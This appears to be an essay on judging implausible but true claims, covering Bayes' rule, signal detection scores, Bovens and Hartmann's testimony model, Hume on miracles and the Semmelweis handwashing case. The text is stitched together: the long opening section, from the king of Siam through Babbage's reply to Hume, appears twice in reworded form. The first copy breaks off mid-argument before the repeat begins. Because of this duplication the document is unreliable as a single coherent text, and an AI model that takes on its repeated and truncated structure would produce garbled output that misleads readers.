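# Can experts, people or AI systems recognise correct claims that sound implausible?

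## When disbelief is reasonable, and how to score a judge

Some correct claims sound false to intelligent people who hear them for the first time. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke told of a king of Siam who believed the Dutch ambassador's strange stories about the Netherlands until the ambassador said that water there sometimes became hard enough in cold weather to bear an elephant. The king replied that he was now sure the man was lying. He was wrong, but it is less clear that he was unreasonable, since he had seen a lot of water, all of it liquid, and travellers sometimes invent stories.

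A claim is implausible to a judge if the judge thinks it unlikely before seeing the evidence offered for it. The existence of ice, for example, was implausible to people in Siam but common knowledge in Amsterdam. Most implausible claims are false, which makes the true ones hard to pick out. For the same reason, a list of truths that experts once rejected cannot settle how good experts are, since a judge who believed everything would have accepted every claim on the list, along with many false ones.

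A judge, whether a scientist, a committee or an AI system, can assess such a claim in three ways. The first is to check it directly. The king could have sent somebody to Amsterdam in January, and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy could try to prove the odd formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent him in 1913. The second is to weigh indirect evidence, as Viennese doctors had to do when Ignaz Semmelweis argued for hand-washing from counts of deaths in maternity wards. The third is to trust or distrust a source, which raises the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. A direct check that works makes the other two nearly irrelevant, but when nobody can run one, the judge has to reason with probabilities.

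### Bayes' rule and the reasonable sceptic

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* gives it in a convenient form that works with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how likely the judge thinks the claim is before counting the new evidence. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds the judge should hold afterwards.

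Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a test is always positive when such claims are true and positive 2% of the time when they are false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 50, which is good evidence by most standards. It raises the probability almost fiftyfold, but only to about 4.8% (posterior odds of 50 to 999), so the sensible verdict is still "probably false". Rejecting the claim is reasonable even if it later turns out to be true. Someone who rejects 21 claims in this position will be wrong about one of them on average, and nobody could tell in advance which one.

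A second positive result of the same strength, independent of the first, brings the odds to 2,500 to 999, or 71%, and a third such result brings the probability above 99%. Two results are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Results from two tests that share a faulty instrument are not independent, and multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

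The prior has to come from outside Bayes' rule. Sometimes a base rate supplies it, meaning the share of true claims among all claims of a given kind, but a claim belongs to many kinds at once. John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), makes this point about a later version of the Siamese story, in which an Indian prince refuses to believe in frost. The prince had never seen water freeze, but he had presumably seen similar changes, such as vapour condensing as it cooled and molten metal setting. Ice was therefore unheard of as a claim about water but only surprising as a claim about what cooling does to things. The choice of kind can greatly change the conclusion. With the likelihood ratio of 50 from above, a person who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends at 4.8%, while a person who starts at 1 in 10 ends at 85%, even though neither has misread the evidence.

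If a judge gives a true claim a prior of exactly zero, no evidence can correct the mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Earman gives the example of proton decay. Physicists have observed an enormous number of protons and have never verified that one decayed, yet they spend money on experiments to detect decay, which would make no sense if they thought it impossible. The example also shows that people can disbelieve a claim and still have reason to test it. A claim with a probability of 4.8% is a bad bet at even money, but a test that would settle it is worth running if it costs less than about a twentieth of what the claim would be worth if true.

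### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

A reasonable judge can be wrong about any one claim, so one famous mistake shows little. We need the judge's record over many claims, both true and false. Psychologists analyse such records with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart. True and false claims can serve as the two types. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm.

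A judge who seems excellent can still accept mostly false claims when true ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are true, and a judge accepts 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. She accepts 8 true claims and, on average, 49.5 false ones, so only about 14% of the claims she accepts are true. She rejects about 940 claims, of which only 2 are true, so more than 99% of her rejections are correct. Anyone who relies on this judge should therefore trust her rejections but investigate the claims she accepts further. Her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), which by Bayes' rule raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 14%.

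The low base rate is the main reason the judge's acceptances are unreliable. If the same judge, with the same ability, assessed 1,000 claims of which half were true, she would accept 425, and 94% of those would be true. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false claims will therefore make its subjects' acceptances look far more trustworthy than they would be in a field where few surprising claims are true.

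For the same reason, plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor score. Our judge gets about 95% of the 1,000 claims right, while a colleague who rejects every claim without reading it gets 99%.

Signal detection theory handles this by splitting performance in two. Imagine that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of how well supported it is, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, a higher one for true claims and a lower one for false claims. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates true from false, whatever her general readiness to accept. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, a teaching page, defines its usual measure, d′, as the distance between the means of the two curves. The criterion is how much support she demands before she accepts. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

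d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 80% gives 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting claims. A judge who accepts 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a d′ of zero, and so does a judge who accepts 90% of each, because neither distinguishes true claims from false ones, although the second accepts claims more readily.

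Rewards and penalties change a person's criterion, which is how readily they say "yes". In an example from the textbook page *Theory of Signal Detection*, people who stand to gain $1 for a hit and lose $10 for an error become more conservative about saying "yes", though they are no worse at detecting the signal. This matters for complaints about closed-minded experts, because experts can miss a discovery through low sensitivity or a strict criterion, and we can tell which only by also checking how they judged false claims.

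If our judge keeps her d′ of 2.49 but tightens her criterion until she accepts only 1% of false claims, her hit rate drops to about 56%, and her list shrinks to about 16 claims, of which 36% are true. If she accepts only one false claim in a thousand, 73% of the claims on her list are true, but she misses seven of the ten true claims. No criterion lets her catch most of the true claims while keeping her list mostly true; she would need better sensitivity for that. The right criterion depends on what the verdict is for. Someone choosing which ideas deserve a cheap first test should use a more lenient one than someone licensing a drug.

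The formulas for these measures assume bell curves of equal width. They also require enough true claims to work on, and true implausible claims are scarce by definition. With only ten of them, one lucky verdict can raise the hit rate from 80% to 90% and d′ from 2.49 to 2.93, which looks like a large improvement.

Hits and false alarms treat a verdict as yes or no, but many judges also say how sure they are. Calibration measures how closely their stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated judge gives claims a 20% chance of being true, about a fifth of them turn out true. A judge can be calibrated without being sensitive. One who answers "1%" to every one of our 1,000 claims is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true claims from false ones. The judge with 80% hits may fail in the opposite way. She accepts 80% of the true claims, but only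 14% of the claims she accepts are true. If she confuses the two percentages and says she is 80% sure of each claim she accepts, she is badly overconfident.

### Judging a claim and its source together

The king of Siam rejected the ambassador's claim and also revised his opinion of the ambassador, whom he had thought honest. Both revisions drew on the same evidence. It is possible to make both consistently, though it may seem circular to conclude that a witness is lying because his claim is incredible, and then to give his word no weight as support for the claim.

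In *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) model a source as either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source answers at random, asserting the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. The judge starts with a probability r that the source is reliable. The chance of hearing the claim asserted is then r + (1 − r)a if the claim is true and (1 − r)a if it is false. The judge uses these chances in Bayes' rule to update her probability that the claim is true.

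Let r be 0.9 and let the claim's prior probability be 0.01. The results depend heavily on a and on the number of sources:

| a | Independent sources asserting the claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one | 16% | 15% |
| 0.01 | one | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | two | 79% | 74% |
| 0.5 | three | 99% | 93% |

In 10,000 cases like the one in the top row, the claim is true 100 times. Reliable sources assert it in 90 of those cases, and unreliable ones assert it by luck in 5. In the 9,900 cases where the claim is false, reliable sources deny it, but half of the 990 unreliable ones, 495, assert it. Of the 590 assertions, 95 are true (16%) and 90 come from reliable sources (15%). The judge started out 90% sure that her source was reliable and now thinks it is probably worthless, yet its assertion has raised her belief in the claim sixteenfold, from 1% to 16%. This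 reasoning is neither circular nor contradictory. The king reacted similarly, except that he became certain.

With a at 0.01, the 990 unreliable sources produce only about 10 false assertions, against 90 true ones. The judge ends up 90% sure of the claim, and her trust in the source is unchanged. In general, trust falls when a is greater than the claim's prior probability, stays the same when they are equal, and rises when a is smaller. The effect on trust therefore depends on how readily an unreliable source would have made this particular claim. If the source was answering a yes-or-no question, a may well be near a half, but if it volunteered one specific claim out of hundreds it might have made, a is tiny.

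The distinction is old. Richard Price, a friend of Bayes, argued in the 1760s that we routinely believe very improbable reports, such as a newspaper's announcement of a winning lottery number, and that a witness who is right nine times in ten therefore makes any event she reports 90% probable. Earman works through the mathematics, following the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and finds Price half right. In a lottery, a witness who misreads the ticket could name any of the wrong numbers, so she is very unlikely to name a particular one by mistake, and her report is 90% credible however many tickets there are. But if she reports the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, with the same error rate, she reports every misperceived black ball as white, and when she says "white" the probability that she is right is 1 in 112. Even in the lottery, the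 90% figure no longer holds if the witness has a side bet on the number she announces. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, makes the same distinction: an improbable report need not lower a witness's credibility if the outcome was improbable only because it was so specific.

The table's last two rows show the effect of agreement between sources. A single assertion at a = 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 19. Two independent assertions have a ratio of 361, because two sources would both assert a false claim only if both were guessing and both guessed "yes". The second assertion raises belief in the claim from 16% to 79%. Trust in each source, which fell to 15% after one report, recovers to 74%, and a third source raises it above its starting level. McGrew says that independent witnesses "give back" the credibility that one of them lost. Madsen and co-authors compared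 people's own revisions of trust with the model, and describe the predicted path as U-shaped. These gains depend on the sources being independent. If the second source merely copied the first, belief stays at 16%.

Agreement on an odd claim can count for more than agreement on an ordinary one, which Bovens and Hartmann call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent witnesses name the same culprit, and each has an even chance of being reliable or of guessing at random. In their model, if there were two equally likely suspects, the probability that the witnesses are right is 90%. If there were a hundred, the accusation was far less likely to begin with, but the probability is now 99%, because two witnesses who were guessing would seldom pick the same name.

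The model is crude. It allows only for sources that are always right and sources that make claims at random, but real sources are mostly right and sometimes wrong. It also leaves out habitual liars, whose assertions would be evidence against what they say. Finally, it requires a value for a, and people seldom know how a stranger talks about things he doesn't understand.

### Hume, and the demand for extraordinary evidence

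The best-known argument for refusing to believe witnesses is in "Of Miracles", an essay the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1748. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. He argued that we believe in laws of nature because experience has been uniform. For example, nobody in any age or country has observed a dead man come back to life. All that experience counts against a witness who reports a resurrection, so testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume would "weigh the one miracle against the other" and reject the greater. In the second half of the essay, he argued that no testimony on record has come close to meeting this standard. The witnesses were too few or too obscure, people love hearing and repeating tales of wonders, the stories thrive among the uneducated, and each religion's miracles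 count as evidence against those of its rivals.

Hume's maxim is sound as a claim about probability. If the miracle would almost certainly have led to the report, then the report makes the miracle more likely than not only when the miracle's prior probability is greater than the chance of getting such a report without a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from Bayes' rule. Earman objects that, read this way, the maxim is empty, because it amounts to saying that testimony makes a miracle credible when it is strong enough to do so. Hume's eighteenth-century opponents all agreed with that.

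Hume wanted something stronger, but his example of ice makes that hard to defend. He wrote that the Indian prince "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports of frost, but he also allowed that very strong testimony could have persuaded the prince. That raises the question of why testimony could not also establish a resurrection. Hume answered that freezing was not contrary to the prince's experience, only not "conformable" to it, since the prince had never been anywhere cold. Earman thinks this distinction fails. Our species probably arose in a hot climate, so there was a time when all human experience was like the prince's, and a rule that treats uniform experience as proof would have required everyone alive to dismiss ice as impossible. If uniform experience instead yields only a very high probability, then enough testimony can overcome it.

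Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, replied to Hume in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability if they tell the truth more often than not. Earman shows that even less reliable witnesses can do this, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. For example, if each witness would report a miracle 90% of the time when one had occurred and 60% of the time when none had, each report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 35 such reports, if independent, would outweigh a prior of one in a million.

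Hume's defenders go after the word "independent", and this seems to me the stronger ground.

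## When disbelief is reasonable, and how to score a judge

Some correct claims sound false to intelligent people at first. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke told of a king of Siam who believed the Dutch ambassador's strange stories about the Netherlands until the ambassador said that water there sometimes became so hard in cold weather that it could hold an elephant. The king replied that he was now sure the ambassador was lying. He was wrong, but his disbelief may have been reasonable, since he had seen a great deal of water, all of it liquid, and travellers sometimes make things up.

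A claim is implausible if the person judging it thinks it unlikely before seeing the evidence offered for it. The same claim can therefore be implausible to one judge and obvious to another, as the existence of ice was to people in Siam and Amsterdam. Because most implausible claims are false, the true ones are hard to pick out, and a list of truths that experts once rejected cannot settle how good experts are. A judge who believed everything would have accepted every truth on that list, but also the many false claims that the list leaves out.

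A judge, whether a scientist, a committee or an AI system, can assess such a claim in three ways. The first is to check it directly. The king could have sent somebody to Amsterdam in January, and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy could try to prove the odd formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent him in 1913. The second is to weigh indirect evidence, as Viennese doctors had to do when Ignaz Semmelweis argued for hand-washing from counts of deaths in maternity wards. The third is to decide whether to trust the source, which raises the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. A successful direct check makes the other two nearly irrelevant, but when nobody can run one, the judge has to reason with probabilities.

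### Bayes' rule and the reasonable sceptic

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* gives it in a convenient form that works with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior probability is how likely the judge thinks the claim is before counting the new evidence. The prior odds express the same judgement as a ratio, so a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that the judge should hold afterwards.

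Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a test for it is always positive if the claim is true and positive 2% of the time if it is false. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which is good evidence by most standards. It raises the probability almost fiftyfold, but only to about 4.8% (odds of 50 to 999), so the sensible verdict is still "probably false". Even if the claim later turns out to be true, rejecting it on this evidence was reasonable. Someone who rejects 21 claims in this position will be wrong about one of them on average, and nobody could say in advance which one.

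A second positive result of the same strength, independent of the first, brings the odds to 2,500 to 999, a probability of 71%, and a third brings the probability above 99%. Results are independent if, among true claims, one result makes the other neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among false claims. Two tests that share a faulty instrument fail this condition, and multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

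The prior has to come from outside Bayes' rule. Sometimes it comes from a base rate, the share of true claims among all claims of a given kind, but a claim belongs to many kinds at once. John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), makes this point about a later version of the Siamese story, in which an Indian prince refuses to believe in frost. The prince had never seen water freeze, but he must have seen similar changes, such as vapour condensing as it cooled and molten metal setting. Ice was therefore unheard of as a claim about water but only surprising as a claim about what cooling does to things. The choice of kind can lead two people who both read the evidence correctly to opposite conclusions. With the likelihood ratio of 50 from above, a person who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends at 4.8%, while a person who starts at 1 in 10 ends at 85%.

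A prior of exactly zero is worse than a low one, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could correct the prior if it were wrong. Earman gives the example of proton decay. Physicists have observed an enormous number of protons and have never verified that one decayed, yet they spend money on experiments to detect a decay, which would make no sense if they thought it was impossible. The example also shows that people can disbelieve a claim and still have reason to test it. If a claim has a probability of 4.8%, it makes sense to bet against it at even money, but a test that would settle it is worth running if it costs less than about a twentieth of what it would be worth to learn that the claim is true.

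### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

A reasonable judge can be wrong about any one claim, so one famous mistake shows little. A fair score covers many of the judge's decisions, on both true and false claims. Psychologists have a set of tools for this called signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) presents the theory as applicable to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart. If the two types are true and false claims, accepting a true claim is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm.

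When few claims are true, a judge who accepts 80% of the true ones and only 5% of the false ones will still accept mostly false claims. If 10 out of 1,000 claims are true, she accepts on average 8 true claims and 49.5 false ones, so only 14% of the claims she accepts are true. She rejects about 940 claims, of which only 2 are true, so more than 99% of her rejections are correct. It therefore makes sense to trust her rejections and to treat her acceptance of a claim as a reason to investigate it further. In Bayes' rule, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), which raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to 14%.

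The low base rate is the main reason so many of the claims the judge accepts are false. With the same ability, she would accept 425 of 1,000 claims if half were true, and 94% of those she accepted would be true. An experiment that mixes true and false claims in equal numbers will therefore make its subjects' acceptances look far more trustworthy than they would be in a field where true surprises are rare.

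Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor score for the same reason. This judge gets about 95% of the original 1,000 claims right, while a colleague who rejects every claim without reading it gets 99%.

Signal detection theory handles the problem by splitting performance in two. Imagine that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of how well supported it is, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, a higher one for true claims and a lower one for false claims. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates true from false, whatever her general readiness to accept. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, a teaching page, defines its usual measure, d′, as the distance between the means of the two curves. The criterion is how much support she demands before she accepts. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

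d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For 80% hits and 5% false alarms the values are 0.84 and −1.64, which makes d′ about 2.49 and c about 0.40. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting claims. A judge who accepts 30% of both true and false claims and one who accepts 90% of both differ in c, but both have a d′ of zero because their verdicts don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

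Rewards and penalties move the criterion. The textbook page *Theory of Signal Detection* gives the example of people who gain $1 for a hit and lose $10 for an error. They become more conservative about saying "yes" without becoming worse at detecting the signal. Complaints about closed-minded experts often overlook this distinction. An expert can miss a discovery because of low sensitivity or a strict criterion, and we can tell which only by also checking how the expert judged false claims.

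Suppose the judge keeps her d′ of 2.49 but becomes strict enough to accept only 1% of false claims. Her hit rate drops to about 56%, and her list shrinks to about 16 claims, of which 36% are true. If she accepts only one false claim in a thousand, 73% of the claims on her list are true, but she misses seven of the ten true claims. To accept fewer false claims without missing more true ones, she would need better sensitivity. The right criterion depends on how the verdict will be used. It should be looser for choosing which ideas deserve a cheap first test than for licensing a drug.

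These measures also have weaknesses. The formulas assume bell curves of equal width. They also need enough true claims, and true implausible claims are scarce. With only ten, one lucky verdict can make a judge look much better, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% and d′ from 2.49 to 2.93.

Many judges say how sure they are as well as answering yes or no, and they can also be scored on calibration, the agreement between their stated confidence and the share of their answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated judge gives claims a 20% chance of being true, about a fifth of them turn out true. A judge can be well calibrated without being sensitive. One who answers "1%" to every one of the 1,000 claims is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true claims from the false ones. The judge with 80% hits is sensitive but may be poorly calibrated. She accepts 80% of the true claims,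 but only 14% of the claims she accepts are true. If she confuses these two figures and says she is 80% sure of each claim she accepts, she is badly overconfident.

### Judging a claim and its source together

The king of Siam rejected the claim and also revised his opinion of the ambassador, whom he had taken for an honest man. Making both revisions on the same evidence can be consistent, though it may look circular because the reasoning seems to be that the claim is incredible, so the witness must be a liar, so his word doesn't support the claim.

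Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, model a source as either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source answers at random, asserting the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. The judge does not know which kind of source she faces and starts with a probability r that it is reliable. The chance of hearing the claim asserted is then r + (1 − r)a if the claim is true and (1 − r)a if it is false. She uses these chances in Bayes' rule to update her probability that the claim is true.

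Let r be 0.9 and let the claim's prior probability be 0.01. The results depend heavily on a and on the number of sources:

| a | Independent sources asserting the claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one | 16% | 15% |
| 0.01 | one | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | two | 79% | 74% |
| 0.5 | three | 99% | 93% |

The top row is easier to understand by counting cases. In 10,000 situations, the claim is true 100 times. Reliable sources assert it in 90 of those, and unreliable ones assert it, by luck, in 5. The claim is false 9,900 times. Reliable sources then deny it, but 990 of the sources are unreliable and half of those, 495, assert it. Of the 590 assertions, 95 are true (16%) and 90 come from reliable sources (15%). The judge started out 90% sure of her source and now thinks it is probably unreliable, yet its assertion has raised her belief in the claim sixteenfold,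 from 1% to 16%. These two revisions are consistent. The king's reaction was somewhat similar, except that he became certain.

With a at 0.01, the 990 unreliable sources make only about 10 false assertions, against 90 true ones. The judge ends up 90% sure of the claim, and her trust in the source is unchanged. In general, trust falls when a is greater than the claim's prior probability, stays the same when they are equal, and rises when a is smaller. So it matters how likely an unreliable source was to make this particular claim. If the source was answering a yes-or-no question, a may well be near a half. If it volunteered one specific claim out of hundreds it might have made, a is tiny.

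The distinction is an old one. In the 1760s Richard Price, a friend of Bayes, argued that people routinely and rightly believe very improbable reports, such as a newspaper's announcement of a winning lottery number, and that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, any event she reports is 90% probable. Earman works through the mathematics, following the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and finds Price half right. A witness who misreads a lottery ticket could name any of the wrong numbers, so she rarely names a particular number by mistake, and her report is 90% credible however many tickets there are. If she instead reports the colour of a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, again with one error in ten, she calls every black ball she misperceives "white", so the probability that she is right when she says "white" is 1 in 112. The 90% figure also fails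 in the lottery if she has a side bet on the number she announces. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that an improbable report does not lower a witness's credibility if the outcome was improbable only because it was so specific.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of agreement between sources. A single assertion at a = 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 19. Two independent assertions have a ratio of 361, because two guessers would both have to guess "yes", and belief rises to 79%. Trust in each source, which had fallen to 15% after one report, recovers to 74%. McGrew says agreement can "give back" the credibility that one witness lost. A third source raises trust above its starting level. Madsen and co-authors, who compared the model with how people revised their trust, describe the path it predicts as U-shaped.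 These gains depend on the sources being independent, and if the second merely copied the first, belief stays at 16%.

Agreement on something odd can even count for more than agreement on something ordinary, which Bovens and Hartmann call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent witnesses, who each have an even chance of being reliable and otherwise guess, name the same culprit. They are 90% likely to be right if there were two equally likely suspects, and 99% likely if there were a hundred. With a hundred suspects, the accusation was far less likely to be true beforehand, but two guessers would rarely pick the same name.

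The model is crude. It allows only perfect sources and random ones, whereas real sources are mostly right and sometimes wrong. It also leaves out habitual liars, whose assertions are evidence against what they say. Finally, it needs a value for a, and people seldom know how a stranger talks about subjects he doesn't understand.

### Hume, and the demand for extraordinary evidence

The best-known argument for disbelieving witnesses is in "Of Miracles", a 1748 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. He argued that people believe in laws of nature because experience has been uniform; nobody, in any age or country, has observed a dead man come back to life. All that experience is evidence against a witness who reports a resurrection, so no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Hume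 would "weigh the one miracle against the other" and reject the greater. In the second half of the essay, he argued that no recorded testimony has come close to meeting this standard. The witnesses were too few or too obscure, people love wonders and enjoy passing them on, the stories flourish among the uneducated, and each religion's miracles are evidence against those of its rivals.

Philosophers dispute how to translate Hume's maxim into probabilities, but on one natural reading it is sound. If the miracle would almost certainly have led to the report, then the report makes the miracle more likely than not only when the miracle's prior probability is greater than the chance of getting such a report without a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from Bayes' rule. Earman prefers a slightly different reading, but complains that the maxim is then empty because it reduces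 to the claim that testimony makes a miracle credible when it is strong enough to do so. Hume's eighteenth-century opponents all agreed with that.

Hume wanted something stronger, but the example of ice is a problem for his argument. He wrote that the Indian prince "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports of frost, but he also allowed that very strong testimony could have convinced him. This raises the question of why testimony couldn't also establish a resurrection. Hume answered that freezing was not contrary to the prince's experience, only not "conformable" to it, since the prince had never been anywhere cold. Earman thinks this distinction fails. Humans probably arose in a hot climate, so there was a time when all human experience was like the prince's, and a rule that treats uniform experience as proof would have obliged everyone alive to dismiss ice as impossible. If uniform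 experience yields only a very high probability instead, then enough testimony can overcome it.

Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, argued in reply to Hume in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough: each witness must be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. For example, witnesses might be so gullible that they would report a miracle 60% of the time when none had occurred and 90% of the time when one had. Each report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 35 independent reports would make a miracle with a prior probability of one in a million more likely than not.

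The strongest defence of Hume disputes that "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that even witnesses who have never conspired lack the independence that Babbage's sum requires, though he conceded that a version of the reply works if the evidential weight of each further witness does not fall too quickly. Earman himself appeals to dependence between witnesses when he discusses people who say that aliens abducted them. They draw similar captors and tell similar stories, and he attributes the similarity to television. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, defends Hume differently, by denying that his reasoning was mathematical at all, so that sums like Babbage's would not refute it. That defence also removes one obvious way of showing that Hume's argument works.

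Around 1980 the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but it was already current in Hume's day. Earman quotes the pamphleteer Peter Annet to much the same effect and calls the idea a platitude. Bayes' rule lets us calculate how strong the evidence must be. For a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach an even chance and about 19,000 to reach 95%. Evidence this strong can come from several results that may each look quite ordinary. Three independent results with a ratio of 50 each would be enough, because together they give a ratio of 125,000.

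A more serious objection is that the slogan lets whoever finds a claim extraordinary decide how much evidence is enough. The king of Siam could have sincerely appealed to it. So could someone with a badly chosen prior who rejects each good result as insufficient by itself and never combines them. Hume came close to recommending this when he wrote to a friend in 1761 that a man of sense does not run after every silly tale of witches and fairies to examine the evidence. This is reasonable advice on how to spend one's time. Earman shares the attitude and gives alien abductions little credence, but he insists that such an opinion rests on facts about how particular witnesses came to say what they said, and that somebody has to find those facts case by case.

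## Case histories from medicine and natural science

Historians have studied several scientific claims that sounded wrong and turned out to be right. People who accuse experts of being closed-minded often cite four of them: Ignaz Semmelweis on childbed fever, Alfred Wegener on continental drift, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren on stomach ulcers, and Dan Shechtman on crystals with a symmetry that textbooks ruled out. In all four cases, the critics had some good objections, which popular accounts usually omit.

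### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, childbed fever killed far more new mothers in the First Clinic of Vienna's main maternity hospital than in the Second. Doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. Semmelweis, a Hungarian assistant in the First Clinic, found his explanation in 1847, when the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a cut to the finger during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying decaying matter on their hands from the dissecting room and infecting their patients. From late spring that year, he made everyone in the First Clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

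| Deaths from childbed fever per 100 births | First Clinic | Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 1847 (washing in the First Clinic from late spring) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The comparison between the clinics was unusually good for its time. Women did not choose their clinic. The two clinics took new patients on alternating days, with a longer turn for the First Clinic at weekends. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) calls this almost a randomised trial, because it should have made the two groups of women alike. The hospital had also made the clinics swap wards, and the higher death rate remained with the First Clinic.

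The first published figures were much weaker evidence. Semmelweis's friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced in a Viennese journal in December 1847 that mortality had fallen from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, point out that Hebra used April and May, by far the worst months of that year, to represent the whole period before washing. From January to March, without chlorine washing, 27 of 928 women died (2.9%). From June to December, with washing, 56 of 1,841 died (3.0%).

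Semmelweis could explain the months that did not seem to fit his theory. The previous assistant and his students had seldom visited the morgue that winter. The autumn deaths began after the clinic admitted a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb. Staff then used only soap between patients, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her fell ill. Semmelweis responded by requiring staff to wash with chlorine before every examination. But he had found these explanations after seeing the deaths, so a sceptic could fairly ask for another year's figures.

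Johann Klein, who ran the First Clinic, attributed the fall in mortality to natural variation. In 1850 an editorial writer in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* made the same objection, asking who was "not familiar with the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". Kadar and Croft think this objection was the main reason Semmelweis's claim was rejected. The usual explanation is that his supporters had named only corpses as the source of infection. Kadar and Croft disagree because Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, had already published an accurate account in April 1849, which described a midwife who infected many women with one badly cleaned sponge.

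Klein's objection was sound in 1847 but had become weak by the time the Paris editorial repeated it. Wieger's figures included 1848, when 45 of 3,556 women died in the First Clinic. At the average rate for 1841–46, about 350 would have died, and the clinic's mortality had not been so low since 1822. Mortality could fall for other reasons, as it did in 1847 in the Second Clinic, where nobody was washing in chlorine. But the two clinics shared a building, and a passing epidemic would not explain why the long-standing gap in mortality between them closed when one changed its practice.

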